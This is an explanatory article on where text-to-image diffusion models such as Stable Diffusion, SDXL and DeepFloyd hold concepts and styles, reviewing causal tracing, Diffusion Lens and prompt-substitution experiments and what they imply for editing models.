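# Where text-to-image models hold concepts and styles, and whether knowing the place helps to edit them

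## What a text-to-image model consists of, and what locating a concept in it can mean

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. By training on captioned images, often billions of them, it learns to draw everyday objects, imitate painters, reproduce cartoon characters and depict the holder of an office such as the US presidency. Since about 2023, several research groups have tried to find out which parts of a model are responsible for one such ability. They are partly curious about how the networks work, but the knowledge could also help with editing. An artist may want her style removed from a model, or an office may have a new holder, and retraining a whole model to make one correction takes far more computation than changing a few of its weights.

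Much of this research uses Stable Diffusion, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card. A convenient example is version 1.5 with the prompt "A house in the style of Van Gogh", which comes from the experiments in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024).

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.5 consists of three networks. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a U-Net generates the image in a compressed form, and an autoencoder converts between that form and pixels.

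The text encoder is the language half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a start marker, an end marker and padding, and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each of 77 positions, according to Lilly Tech Systems' *How Stable Diffusion Works*. The encoder has twelve blocks, each with a self-attention layer, which passes information between tokens, and a small feedforward network. A token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "house" contains nothing about Van Gogh, while the vector at the last token of "Van Gogh" can contain information about both the house and the painter. Researchers call that position the last subject token.

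The U-Net works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) argued in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that viewers do not notice, and that a generative model should not use its capacity on that detail. They first trained an autoencoder to compress images, then trained the generator on the latents. In Stable Diffusion, the autoencoder reduces a 512 × 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, arranged as a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position.

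To train the U-Net, the developers took the latent $z_0$ of a captioned image, drew a timestep $t$ and mixed in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so the latent is almost pure noise at the last timestep. The U-Net received the noisy latent, the timestep and the text vectors $c$, and was trained to predict the noise by minimizing the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$. Rombach and colleagues had trained the text encoder and U-Net together, but Stable Diffusion's developers kept the CLIP encoder frozen, according to a copy of their README on GitLink. Its 123 million weights therefore came entirely from CLIP's own training, and only the U-Net's 860 million weights were trained to generate images.

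Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from a latent of pure noise. The U-Net predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon$ in it, and rearranging the formula above gives an estimate of the finished latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Early estimates are poor, so the sampler (the rule for getting from one step to the next) moves the latent only part of the way toward each one. It combines the estimate with slightly less noise than before and feeds the result to the U-Net again. By default this happens 50 times, after which the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels. With a deterministic sampler, the same prompt and starting noise give the same picture. Experimenters therefore fix the noise, change one thing inside the model, and attribute any difference in the picture to that change.

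### Inside the U-Net

The U-Net is named for its shape. Down blocks move the latent to coarser and coarser grids, a middle block works at the coarsest one, and up blocks return it to full size. Skip connections carry the output of the down blocks to the up blocks of the same grid size, which preserves fine detail. The following layout comes from the configuration in Hugging Face's *sd v1 5 unet* and from the layer list for version 1.4, which has the same architecture, in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023).

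| Block | Grid | Numbers per position | Cross-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down 1 | 64 × 64 | 320 | 2 |
| Down 2 | 32 × 32 | 640 | 2 |
| Down 3 | 16 × 16 | 1,280 | 2 |
| Down 4 | 8 × 8 | 1,280 | 0 |
| Middle | 8 × 8 | 1,280 | 1 |
| Up 1 | 8 × 8 | 1,280 | 0 |
| Up 2 | 16 × 16 | 1,280 | 3 |
| Up 3 | 32 × 32 | 640 | 3 |
| Up 4 | 64 × 64 | 320 | 3 |

Basu, Zhao and colleagues count 70 layers. Going by the layers' names, 22 are residual layers, and there are 16 each of self-attention, cross-attention and feedforward layers. A residual layer uses convolution to compute an update for each position from its neighbours, then adds the update to the layer's input. It also receives the timestep. A feedforward layer processes each position separately.

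Attention layers let distant positions exchange information. Each position $i$ produces a query vector, each possible source $j$ offers a key vector and a value vector, and the position takes an average of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. In a self-attention layer of the U-Net, queries, keys and values all come from the image positions. In a cross-attention layer the queries come from the image and the rest comes from the prompt:

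$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,c, \qquad V = W_V\,c$$

with $\varphi(z_t)$ standing for the image features at that layer and the three $W$ matrices for learned weights. On the 16 × 16 grid, for instance, each of 256 positions compares its query with 77 keys and gets 77 weights that sum to one. A position that will become part of the roof may put most of its weight on "house".

The prompt reaches the image only at these 16 layers, so every other layer gets information about the prompt only through them. The keys and values depend on the text alone, so they stay the same through all 50 steps while the queries change. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are also small: the widths in the table imply about 19 million weights for all 16 layers together, or about 2% of the U-Net. This makes them an attractive place to edit if changing them can change the concept.

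Layer numbering can confuse readers who compare papers. Code libraries count blocks from zero, so "up-blocks.1" is the second up block. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues number only the cross-attention layers, whereas the list of 70 includes layers of every type. By coincidence, SDXL, a larger successor of Stable Diffusion, has 70 cross-attention layers alone.

### Guidance

Left to itself, the U-Net follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they replaced the condition (a class label, in their experiments) with an empty token at random some of the time, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. During generation the network runs twice per step, and the sampler uses a combination of the two predictions:

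$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Many text-to-image papers and programs write the same thing with an empty caption $\varnothing$ and a scale $s$, as in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022):

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

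The two agree when $s = 1 + w$, so Stable Diffusion's default scale of 7.5 corresponds to $w = 6.5$. Guidance pushes each step away from what the model would generate without a prompt and towards what is specific to the given prompt, so samples match the prompt better and vary less.

Guidance also magnifies the effect of changing a layer. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues change one layer during the prompted run and leave the empty run alone. If the change shifts the prompted prediction by $\delta$, the guided prediction at that step shifts by $7.5\,\delta$, so an effect that looks large in the picture may start as a small one in the layer.

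### Transformer generators

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer, a long stack of near-identical blocks that process the image as a sequence of patches. The stack has no down or up blocks, so a layer's location is mainly its depth. In these two models, image patches and text tokens also share the same attention layers, so there are no separate cross-attention layers in which to look for a concept. The text vectors change from block to block instead of staying fixed.

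### The CLIP score

Experiments of this kind produce thousands of images, too many to judge by eye, so researchers need an automatic test of whether a concept is present. The standard one is the CLIP score. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a vector $e_I$, its text encoder turns a text into a vector $e_T$, and the score is their similarity, usually the cosine of the angle between them:

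$$\text{CLIP score} = \frac{e_I \cdot e_T}{\|e_I\|\,\|e_T\|}$$

Some papers use the full prompt as the text, and others use only the concept's name. Scores span a narrow range, so a drop of a few hundredths can matter. When Basu, Zhao and colleagues compared unedited Stable Diffusion's imitations of fifty artists with the artists' names, the average score was 0.29. The score can also fall for reasons unrelated to the concept.

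### Four claims in one sentence

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues report that style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 "can be controlled from Layer 8". If cross-attention layers are counted in the order the data passes through them, layer 8 is in the second up block, on the 16 × 16 grid, whether the count starts at zero or one. The shorter statement "the style is in layer 8" can mean at least four different things.

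Locating a concept can mean finding where it is stored, for example by claiming that the weights of layer 8 hold the information about what a Van Gogh looks like. Researchers most often test such claims with restoration experiments. They corrupt the words "Van Gogh" with noise so that the style disappears, then copy the clean activation of one component into the corrupted run. If the style returns, that component's output carries enough information to produce it. This doesn't show that the component stores the style, because an activation contains whatever earlier layers have put into it. Copying the clean output of the U-Net's last layer at every step would restore the original picture exactly, but that wouldn't show that the last layer stores the style.

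The sentence can also mean that the prompt's information about style enters the image at layer 8. Substitution tests this by giving most cross-attention layers the vectors of "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and a chosen few those of "a house in the style of a painting". If the image loses the Van Gogh look, the style was entering through the chosen layers, though later layers may turn that information into brushstrokes. Papers do not always distinguish the two claims. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues set out to find the layers "where style knowledge corresponding to a particular artist is stored", but they use substitution, which tests where style enters.

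Locating a concept can also mean finding where the model chooses among options the prompt leaves open. "A house by a famous Dutch painter" could mean Van Gogh, Vermeer or Mondrian, and the model settles on one of them at some point between noise and picture. To find that point, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations of one layer at one timestep and predicts which painter the finished image will resemble. The information is present where the probe first succeeds, but a probe can't show whether later layers use it.

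To edit a model, one needs to know which weights control a concept, for example that changing the weights at layer 8 is enough to alter a style. Retraining tests this directly by updating only those weights, through gradient training or a formula, and checking the pictures the model then produces. A layer can control a concept without storing it. Basu, Zhao and colleagues concede this about their own method, which changes one layer of the text encoder. The concept remains in the U-Net, and a carefully optimised prompt might still bring it out. Changing other layers might also be enough to alter the style, so the same edit must be tried there for comparison.

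Each of the four claims can be about a token position or a range of denoising steps as well as a layer, because every cross-attention layer attends to 77 token positions at each of 50 steps.

### Concept, style, layout and identity

In this literature, a concept is anything nameable that a model can draw, such as an object, an attribute, a style, a person or a fact like who holds an office. Style is the manner of depiction (brushwork, palette, line), which can stay the same while the subject changes. Layout is the arrangement of the picture, such as the position and size of a house or the height of the horizon. Identity is what distinguishes an individual from others of its kind, such as Snoopy from other beagles.

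In practice, the wording of the prompts determines what counts as an object, a style or an identity. For style, Basu, Zhao and colleagues combined 80 everyday objects with seven names, from Monet to "baroque", in captions that all end in "in the style of" and a name. Style is then whatever changes when the name changes. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues treat Snoopy as an object, but their test replaces "Snoopy" with "a dog", which by the definitions above removes an identity and keeps the object.

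Van Gogh's sky shows how blurred the line between style and content is. A model asked for a house in his style may well add a swirling night sky that the prompt didn't mention. The swirl is brushwork, so it seems to belong to style. But the sky is also an object in the picture and can fill the upper half of the frame, so it is content and layout too. Not all of his paintings have such a sky; *The Potato Eaters* shows a dim interior. If substituting "a painting" at layer 8 removes the sky, the experiment will record a loss of style, because only the style wording differed between the prompts.

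After Basu, Zhao and colleagues edited Van Gogh's style out of the model, the prompt "Starry night painting" still produced it. The prompt shares no token with "Van Gogh", so the edit did not cover it, though an artist's estate would probably consider it part of the same concept. The researchers' test prompts for Salvador Dalí include a melting watch, where it is even harder to separate the object from the style.

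## Causal tracing: which single component can restore a lost concept

Causal tracing is the usual name for the restoration experiments described above, which corrupt a concept's name in the prompt and then repair one component. Researchers used it on language models before image models. It derives from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies the paths by which a cause produces its effect.

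### Direct and indirect effects

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the basic definitions in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, partly because patients who take it lose weight. Weight is then a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts. Write $x$ for taking the drug, $x^*$ for not taking it, $M(x)$ for the weight a patient would have on the drug, and $Y$ for blood pressure. The indirect effect is the part that passes through weight:

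$$\text{IE} = Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x^*, M(x^*))$$

This compares untreated patients with untreated patients who somehow have the weight that the drug would have given them. The direct effect changes the treatment and holds weight at its untreated value:

$$\text{DE} = Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x^*, M(x^*))$$

A doctor cannot observe $Y(x^*, M(x))$ in a patient, because the patient either took the drug or didn't. In a neural network, researchers can easily produce this mixed case by running the network on one input, saving a layer's activation, and pasting it into a run on another input. In causal tracing, $x$ is the clean prompt, $x^*$ is the corrupted prompt, $M$ is the layer's activation, and $Y$ measures how well the output matches the clean prompt. The method therefore estimates how much of the prompt's effect can pass through one layer.

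Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models to study gender bias. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) then used it to look for facts in GPT-style models. According to Basu, Zhao and colleagues, who adapted the procedure to images, Meng's team located factual knowledge in the middle feedforward layers of GPT-J.

### Three runs of Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4 (their follow-up paper refers to the results as those of version 1.5). For each caption they compared three runs:

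1. In the clean run, the model draws the caption as usual, for example "airplane in the style of Van Gogh".
2. In the corrupted run, Gaussian noise disturbs the embeddings of the words that name the concept, here "Van Gogh". The model still draws something, but without the style.
3. In the restored run, the words stay noisy, but the experimenters overwrite the activation of one layer with its value from the clean model. They do this at every denoising step, and the guided prediction uses the result.

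They repeated the third run for each of the U-Net's 70 layers. In the text encoder, which has 24 layers to test (two in each block), they restored one layer at one token position at a time.

The captions came from templates:

| Attribute | Example | Number of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A photo of a vase in the kitchen | 24 objects × 7 locations = 168 |
| Style | Airplane in the style of Van Gogh | 80 objects × 7 styles = 560 |
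| Colour | A black bag | 80 objects × 7 colours = 560 |
| Action | A giraffe eating | 14 animals × 4 actions = 56 |

The published list of 24 objects contains "tv" twice, so only 161 of the object captions are distinct. For the actions, the researchers asked ChatGPT which animals could eat, run, sit or sprint. They also wrote 96 captions about viewpoint and 96 about the number of objects, but set both groups aside because the undamaged model often draws such prompts wrongly, and tracing can't restore a concept that was missing from the clean picture. None of the captions concerns a fact, such as who is president, or a named character. The same researchers later edited facts and characters in the text encoder, so the evidence that those concepts are held there is whether the edits worked.

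### Scoring the restored pictures

One picture per caption and layer already makes about 94,000 restored U-Net pictures for the four attributes, so the researchers scored them automatically. They defined the average indirect effect of layer $a_i$ through the CLIP score with the original caption $c$:

$$\text{AIE}(a_i) = \text{CLIP}(x^{\text{restored}}_{a_i}, c) - \text{CLIP}(x^{\text{corrupted}}, c)$$

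An earlier version of the paper took the absolute value of this difference, so a layer could get a large effect score even if restoring it moved the picture further from the caption. Basu and colleagues dropped the absolute value in the conference version.

In practice they used the restored picture's score alone, without subtracting the corrupted picture's score, because the corrupted picture is the same whichever layer they restore. This leaves the ranking of layers within one attribute unchanged. But a layer whose restoration does nothing then gets the corrupted picture's score instead of zero, and that score can be fairly high. With noise on "black", for example, the model can still draw a bag, which matches "a black bag" quite well. The scores therefore don't measure how much of the damage a layer repaired, and one can't compare them across attributes. Dividing the indirect effect by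 the gap between the clean and corrupted scores would give the proportion repaired.

Basu and colleagues also observed that pictures faithful to the caption differ little in CLIP score from unfaithful ones, so they needed to choose the threshold carefully. For each attribute, they took ten prompts and had people mark which restored pictures were faithful. They kept the layers whose pictures were faithful on all ten prompts, averaged each layer's CLIP score over the prompts, and used the lowest average as the threshold. Any layer that reached it on the large caption set counted as a causal state.

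Basing the threshold on human ratings is better than choosing it arbitrarily, but ten prompts is a small sample, and the weakest layer that passed sets the threshold for all the others. Because the scores are so close together, a slightly different set of prompts could add or remove several layers. I trust the broad pattern more than any exact count of causal layers.

### The U-Net: many layers, and a different set for each attribute

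Causal states were spread throughout the U-Net, more densely in the up blocks than in the down blocks or the middle block. Different attributes had different causal states. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, colour or action. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle block brought back only action. The causal layers for objects included a residual layer in the second down block, and those for colour included a feedforward layer in the same block.

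Basu, Zhao and colleagues concluded that knowledge is spread across the U-Net, whereas in language models a few neighbouring layers hold facts. They were surprised that cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, mattered so little. They write in their introduction that these layers are not causally important, but their result for action contradicts this.

Part of this surprise may come from the test itself. If an experimenter repairs one of the 16 cross-attention layers, the other 15 still deliver the noisy words, so the repair is unlikely to restore much. Repairing a residual layer is more likely to work because its output includes its own input, so copying the output replaces everything the main path of the network has accumulated up to that point. In the usual implementation, an attention layer outputs only an update, which the network adds to the main path, and the rest of that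 path stays corrupted. If the experimenters copied layer outputs in this form, they compared replacing everything on the main path with replacing a single update to it.

The result for style is even odder given the order of the layers. The first self-attention layer runs before the first cross-attention layer, so nothing from the prompt has reached the image at that step. Given the same latent, the layer would produce the same activation for "Van Gogh" as for the corrupted prompt, and replacing one with the other would change nothing. The clean activation can differ only if it comes from a clean run with its own latents. Both runs start from the same noise, but their latents diverge after the first step, and some steps later the clean latent contains the beginnings of a Van Gogh painting. Restoring the layer brings back style that other layers had already put into that latent. The experiment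 shows that the layer can carry brushwork and texture, and that it carries them better than, for example, the shape of a bicycle, but it can't show that the layer's weights hold what the model learned about Van Gogh.

In a harsher version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the entire caption embedding with noise at every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring the residual layer in the second down block still produced the right objects. They take this as evidence that the activations of some layers work as "signatures" of a concept that can stand in for the prompt. That seems right, but one would expect the same of any layer that receives the clean picture's features at every denoising step.

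### The text encoder: a single layer at a single token

The result was much sharper for the text encoder. For each of the four attributes, only the first self-attention layer, at the last subject token, could restore the concept. Restoring the fourth or fifth self-attention layer at the same token, for instance, left the pictures unfaithful to the caption. The encoder has a GPT-style architecture, but its causal state is in the first self-attention layer, whereas GPT-J's is in the middle feedforward layers. The difference may arise because CLIP was not trained to predict the next word.

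The position is easy to understand, because the last token of "Van Gogh" is the first place where attention can combine the whole name, and every later position can receive the name from there. The depth is harder to interpret. The corruption enters just before this layer and eleven more blocks build on its output, so a repair here passes through nearly all of the encoder's processing. A repair in block six comes after five blocks of attention have already spread the noise to the following tokens. An early layer may therefore restore a concept mainly because everything after it depends on it. In the extreme case, restoring the word embedding itself would recover the picture perfectly but show only that the picture depends on the prompt.

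Dependence of this kind doesn't explain everything. If it did, the ability to restore the concept would decline gradually from layer to layer, but the feedforward layer immediately after the first self-attention layer already fails to restore it. Basu, Zhao and colleagues also used the finding to build an editing method, Diff-QuickFix, which changes one weight matrix in that first self-attention layer. Comparing its edits with edits to other layers gives separate evidence, which matters more than the tracing to someone who wants to edit the model.

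### From restoring to storing

A layer that restores a concept is sufficient to produce it, given the rest of the damaged network. Tracing doesn't test whether the layer is also necessary.

In their follow-up study, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues report that several layers of Stable Diffusion 2.1's U-Net can each restore an object independently, and conclude that an editor would have to change all of them. This follows if each layer holds its own copy of the knowledge. But the layers might instead lie along a single route, each passing the same information to the next. Then restoring any one of them would bring the object back, and changing just one could be enough to edit it. Restoration gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot establish how many layers an editor needs to change.

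Telling them apart requires the reverse experiment, which starts from the clean run and replaces one layer's activation with the corrupted one. If the concept disappears, the layer was necessary, and if it survives, the network has another way to produce it. Prompt substitution comes closer to this reverse test because it starts with an intact prompt.

Restoring a layer at all 50 steps also doesn't show when the layer matters. A layer might carry the concept only during the first ten steps, while the composition forms, or only near the end, when texture appears, and either would count as a causal state. Restoring the layer in a moving window of steps would separate these cases. It would also weaken the effect described above for the first self-attention layer, where progress from the clean run is copied into the corrupted run at every step.

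An embedding with Gaussian noise added corresponds to no real word, so the corrupted run may behave in ways the model never does on an ordinary prompt. Restoring a layer could partly repair this general disturbance, rather than the loss of Van Gogh in particular. Replacing "Van Gogh" with "Monet" would remove the concept while keeping the prompt normal.

### SDXL and DeepFloyd

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues repeated the tracing on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, OpenJourney (a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images generated by Midjourney) and DeepFloyd, which uses Google's T5 language model as its text encoder.

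| Model | Text encoder | Single causal state in the encoder | Causal states in the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4/1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | Yes | Many, spread out |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP ViT-H | Yes | Many, spread out |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-G | No | About 5% of layers |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | No | No strong ones |

Stable Diffusion 2.1 also has a single causal state in its text encoder, even though that encoder has 46 layers rather than 24. The first self-attention layer at the last subject token again restores the concept. In SDXL and DeepFloyd, no single layer does so. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues infer that a unique causal state arises only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself.

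This is plausible, but it rests on two models that have such a state and two that don't, and the two pairs differ in much more than the encoder. SDXL's U-Net receives text vectors from two encoders. Repairing a layer in one leaves the other's output corrupted, so any single repair would probably fail even if each encoder had a causal state of its own. Restoring the first self-attention layer of both at once would test this. In DeepFloyd the explanation probably lies in T5, which lets every token receive information from all the others, including later ones. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues show attention maps in which much of the weight runs from later tokens back to earlier ones, and they give this as the reason edits to the last subject token fail in DeepFloyd. It would also explain the tracing result, since the concept, and the damage to it, would spread over many positions from the first layer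 on.

Results for the U-Nets are harder to interpret. The main text describes the causal states of SDXL as "extremely sparse", while a caption in the appendix calls them only "slightly sparse" in comparison with Stable Diffusion 2.1. I wouldn't put much weight on the 5% figure, because the count depends so much on the cut-off. Sparse causal states may leave an editor fewer places to change, but they can also mean that most of the network needs several layers together to produce a concept. Tracing that restores one layer at a time can't find such combinations.

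DeepFloyd's lack of strong causal states is ambiguous in the same way. The model can draw in Van Gogh's style, so its weights must contain information about it somewhere. The result shows only that no single layer can restore the style. It rules out using tracing to choose which layer to edit, but Basu, Rezaei and colleagues treat it as ruling out edits in the U-Net. They later looked for locations by substituting prompts, including in DeepFloyd.

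### Diffusion Lens: pictures from halfway through the text encoder

If one layer of the text encoder stored a concept, one might expect the concept to be complete soon after that layer. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, developed a way to look. They stop the text encoder after block $l$, apply the normalisation that normally follows the last block, and give the result to the image generator as though the encoder had finished:

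$$I_l = \text{Diff}\big(\text{ln}_f(h^l)\big)$$

Here $h^l$ is the set of vectors after block $l$, at all token positions including the padding, and $\text{ln}_f$ is the final normalisation. The method needs no training, so no trained probe can add information that the encoder lacks. The tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd at every fourth layer, with four random seeds per prompt. Ten annotators and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, answered about 66,560 questions on what the pictures showed, and GPT-4V answered 37% of them. The main results cover only prompts that the full model drew correctly.

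Simple prompts became recognisable in earlier layers than complicated ones. Unless noted, the figures are for DeepFloyd, whose encoder has about as many layers as Stable Diffusion 2.1's. Single objects emerged between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. "A cow" was complete by layer 8, whereas "A pink snail and an orange donut" needed all 24 layers. Objects often appeared well before the relation between them was right. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced a cake with clouds for frosting, and only the last layer produced a cake standing on a cloud.

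Rare concepts also needed more layers. Toker and colleagues compared animals whose Wikipedia pages drew at least 1,500 views a day with animals below 800, and confirmed that the first group appeared more often in the captions of a large training dataset. Kangaroos and other common animals could appear by layer 8. The dik-dik, a small antelope, appeared correctly mostly in the top layers, after pictures of some animal and then a mammal. For thirty celebrities, a human figure appeared first, and recognisable facial features appeared only in the final layers. The researchers conclude that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually, and they contrast this with work that places facts in specific layers.

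This finding agrees with the one-layer result better than the summaries of the two suggest. The gradual retrieval is clearest in DeepFloyd's T5, where causal tracing also found no single state that restores a concept. With Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, the share of correct pictures also rises with depth, but the first layer that gives a meaningful picture already gives something close to the final animal, and later layers mostly refine it. Toker and colleagues found that the two models also differ in which of two nouns appears first. In Stable Diffusion it tended to be the first noun in the sentence, while in DeepFloyd it was more often the noun on which the other depends grammatically, regardless of word order. The encoders seem to build their text vectors in different ways, so one map of locations is unlikely to fit both.

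Even for CLIP, however, Diffusion Lens casts doubt on whether the first self-attention layer stores concepts. It might be better to say that this layer passes on the identity of the name, and later layers use it to build what the U-Net needs to draw the concept. Restoring the layer would then let the later layers do this again. A picture from an intermediate layer would depend on how much had been built by that point.

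The U-Net learned to use the output of the text encoder's last block, so Diffusion Lens may miss a concept that is present much earlier in a form the U-Net can't use. A concept's late appearance is therefore weak evidence that it was retrieved late. Information can also be present in an earlier layer and fail to reach the final picture. When DeepFloyd failed on simple prompts such as a coloured object, about 80% of the failures had a correct picture at some earlier layer.

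*Diffusion Lens* decodes everything the encoder has accumulated after a whole block, at all positions. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025), which aims to isolate the contribution of single sublayers in image encoders, points out this limit. Causal tracing restores one sublayer at one position, so a picture decoded at layer 4 or 8 can't confirm or refute a claim about the first self-attention layer alone. Toker and colleagues suggest that *Diffusion Lens* could extend to individual attention heads and feedforward layers. Applying that extension to the first block of Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder, with and without the restored activation, would show how much of a concept the first self-attention layer supplies.

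## Prompt substitution: which cross-attention layers control style, objects and facts

Prompt substitution starts from an intact prompt, unlike causal tracing. It gives a few cross-attention layers a different prompt and looks for the layers where the switch removes the concept. *P+* (2023), a paper on giving each cross-attention layer its own text vectors, opens with a simple version of the experiment in Stable Diffusion. When the coarse layers, which work on small grids, received "green lizard" and the fine layers, which work on large grids, received "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. With the prompts exchanged, it drew a green cube, so the coarse layers determined the subject and the fine layers determined the colour.

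Basu, Rezaei and colleagues turned this kind of demonstration into a search procedure called LocoGen. For a given type of concept, it looks for the smallest set of adjacent cross-attention layers where a substitute prompt removes or changes the concept. They call these the controlling layers.

### How LocoGen searches

Suppose the prompt is "A house in the style of Van Gogh", with text vectors $c$, and the substitute is "a painting", with text vectors $c'$. In the chosen layers, the model computes its keys and values from the substitute:

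$$K_l = W^K_l c', \qquad V_l = W^V_l c'$$

All other layers continue to use $c$. The starting noise stays the same, and the substitution lasts through every denoising step. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with windows of one layer ($m = 1$) and substitute the prompt in the first window.
2. Generate a picture for every prompt in a test set and average the CLIP scores.
3. Move the window along by one layer and repeat until it reaches the end of the U-Net.
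4. If the best window passes a threshold, stop. Otherwise, increase $m$ by one and start again.

For styles and objects, Basu and colleagues chose the window with the lowest average CLIP score between the picture and the original prompt. For facts, they chose the window with the highest average score between the picture and the substitute prompt. The substitutes for facts were "Joe Biden" for the US president and "Prince Charles" for the British monarch. For objects, they replaced R2D2 with a robot, Snoopy with a dog, Nemo with a fish, and a cat with a dog.

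Prompt substitution works only if every layer normally receives the same text vectors. Newer transformer models change those vectors from block to block, so *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses a different search for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.

Basu and colleagues search only adjacent layers because the number of possible sets grows so quickly. A U-Net with $M$ cross-attention layers has $M - m + 1$ windows of $m$ neighbours, but $\binom{M}{m}$ sets of $m$ layers in total:

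| Cross-attention layers | $m$ | Adjacent windows | All sets of $m$ layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1) | 2 | 15 | 120 |
| 16 | 3 | 14 | 560 |
| 70 (SDXL) | 3 | 68 | 54,740 |
| 70 | 5 | 66 | 12,103,014 |

Some restriction is unavoidable for SDXL, though not necessarily this one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't need the restriction, because testing all 120 pairs with 50 prompts each would take 6,000 pictures, far fewer than the roughly 94,000 that the causal tracing of the U-Net required. Even testing all 560 triples would take only 28,000.

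The choice of $m$ is less precise than the algorithm suggests, because Basu and colleagues list the values they chose but give no numerical threshold. Another team therefore couldn't reproduce the stopping rule exactly. In an appendix, they say they first chose $m = 2$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5, after fixing the start of the window at layer 8 and letting it grow. At $m = 2$ the Van Gogh style had largely disappeared from the picture of the house, and the CLIP score hardly changed at larger values. For the other models, they searched near the value of $m$ that covers a similar share of the layers.

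### The controlling layers in four models

The table gives the first layer of each window, with $m$ in brackets.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 (2) | 6 (2) | 6 (2) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 (2 or 3) | 8 (3) | 7 (3) |
| OpenJourney | 8 (2) | 6 (2) | 6 (2) |
| SDXL | 45 (3) | 15 (5) | 45 (3 or 5) |

Basu and colleagues give inconsistent values of $m$, the number of layers to edit, for two of the entries. For style in Stable Diffusion 2.1, $m$ is 2 in the main text but 3 in a figure caption and the appendix. For facts in SDXL, it is 3 in the text and 5 in the caption.

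The layer numbers are also easy to misread. One appendix numbers the key and value matrices separately, from 0 to 31, and number 8 in that list belongs to the third down block. The results must use a different count, because Basu and colleagues write that a window starting at layer 8 of 16 can contain up to nine layers, which is true if the layers run from 1 to 16. On that count, style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 enters at layers 8 and 9, the first two cross-attention layers of the second up block. Objects and facts enter at layers 6 and 7, the last cross-attention layer of the down blocks and the only one in the middle block.

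The windows are small in every case, with three of SDXL's 70 layers making up about 4%. But the types of concept that are grouped together differ between models. Objects and facts share a window in Stable Diffusion 1.5, objects and style share one in version 2.1, and style and facts share a starting layer in SDXL. If "fact" were a natural category inside these networks, one might expect it to be grouped with the same type of concept each time. The category is also narrow, since it covers only two offices, and in both cases the substitution replaces one office-holder's face with another's.

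OpenJourney has the same controlling layers as Stable Diffusion 1.5 for style, objects and facts. Basu and colleagues infer that the locations depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data. OpenJourney is a poor test of this because its developers made it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion's trained weights on Midjourney images. The match may only mean that fine-tuning didn't change which layers control each type. The locations could come from the architecture, the original training data or chance events early in training, all of which the two models share.

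Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a better test of whether architecture fixes the locations, because it has a similar U-Net but a different text encoder, and its developers trained it separately. If architecture did fix them, objects and facts should start at layer 6 there too, but objects start at layer 8 and facts at layer 7. Basu and colleagues suggest that the text encoder accounts for the difference, which is possible. Training one architecture twice, with the same data and encoder but different random starting weights, would show how much the locations vary by chance.

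### DeepFloyd: a location for each prompt

In DeepFloyd, the substitution worked with $m = 3$, but the controlling layers depended on the prompt rather than on the type of concept. Basu and colleagues changed the British monarch by substituting the prompt from layer 6, and the US president by substituting it from layer 12. The substitution also started at layer 12 for Van Gogh's style, but at layer 16 for Monet's. Their layer list implies 22 cross-attention layers, with the monarch's window in the down blocks and the president's in the up blocks, even though the two facts are of the same kind.

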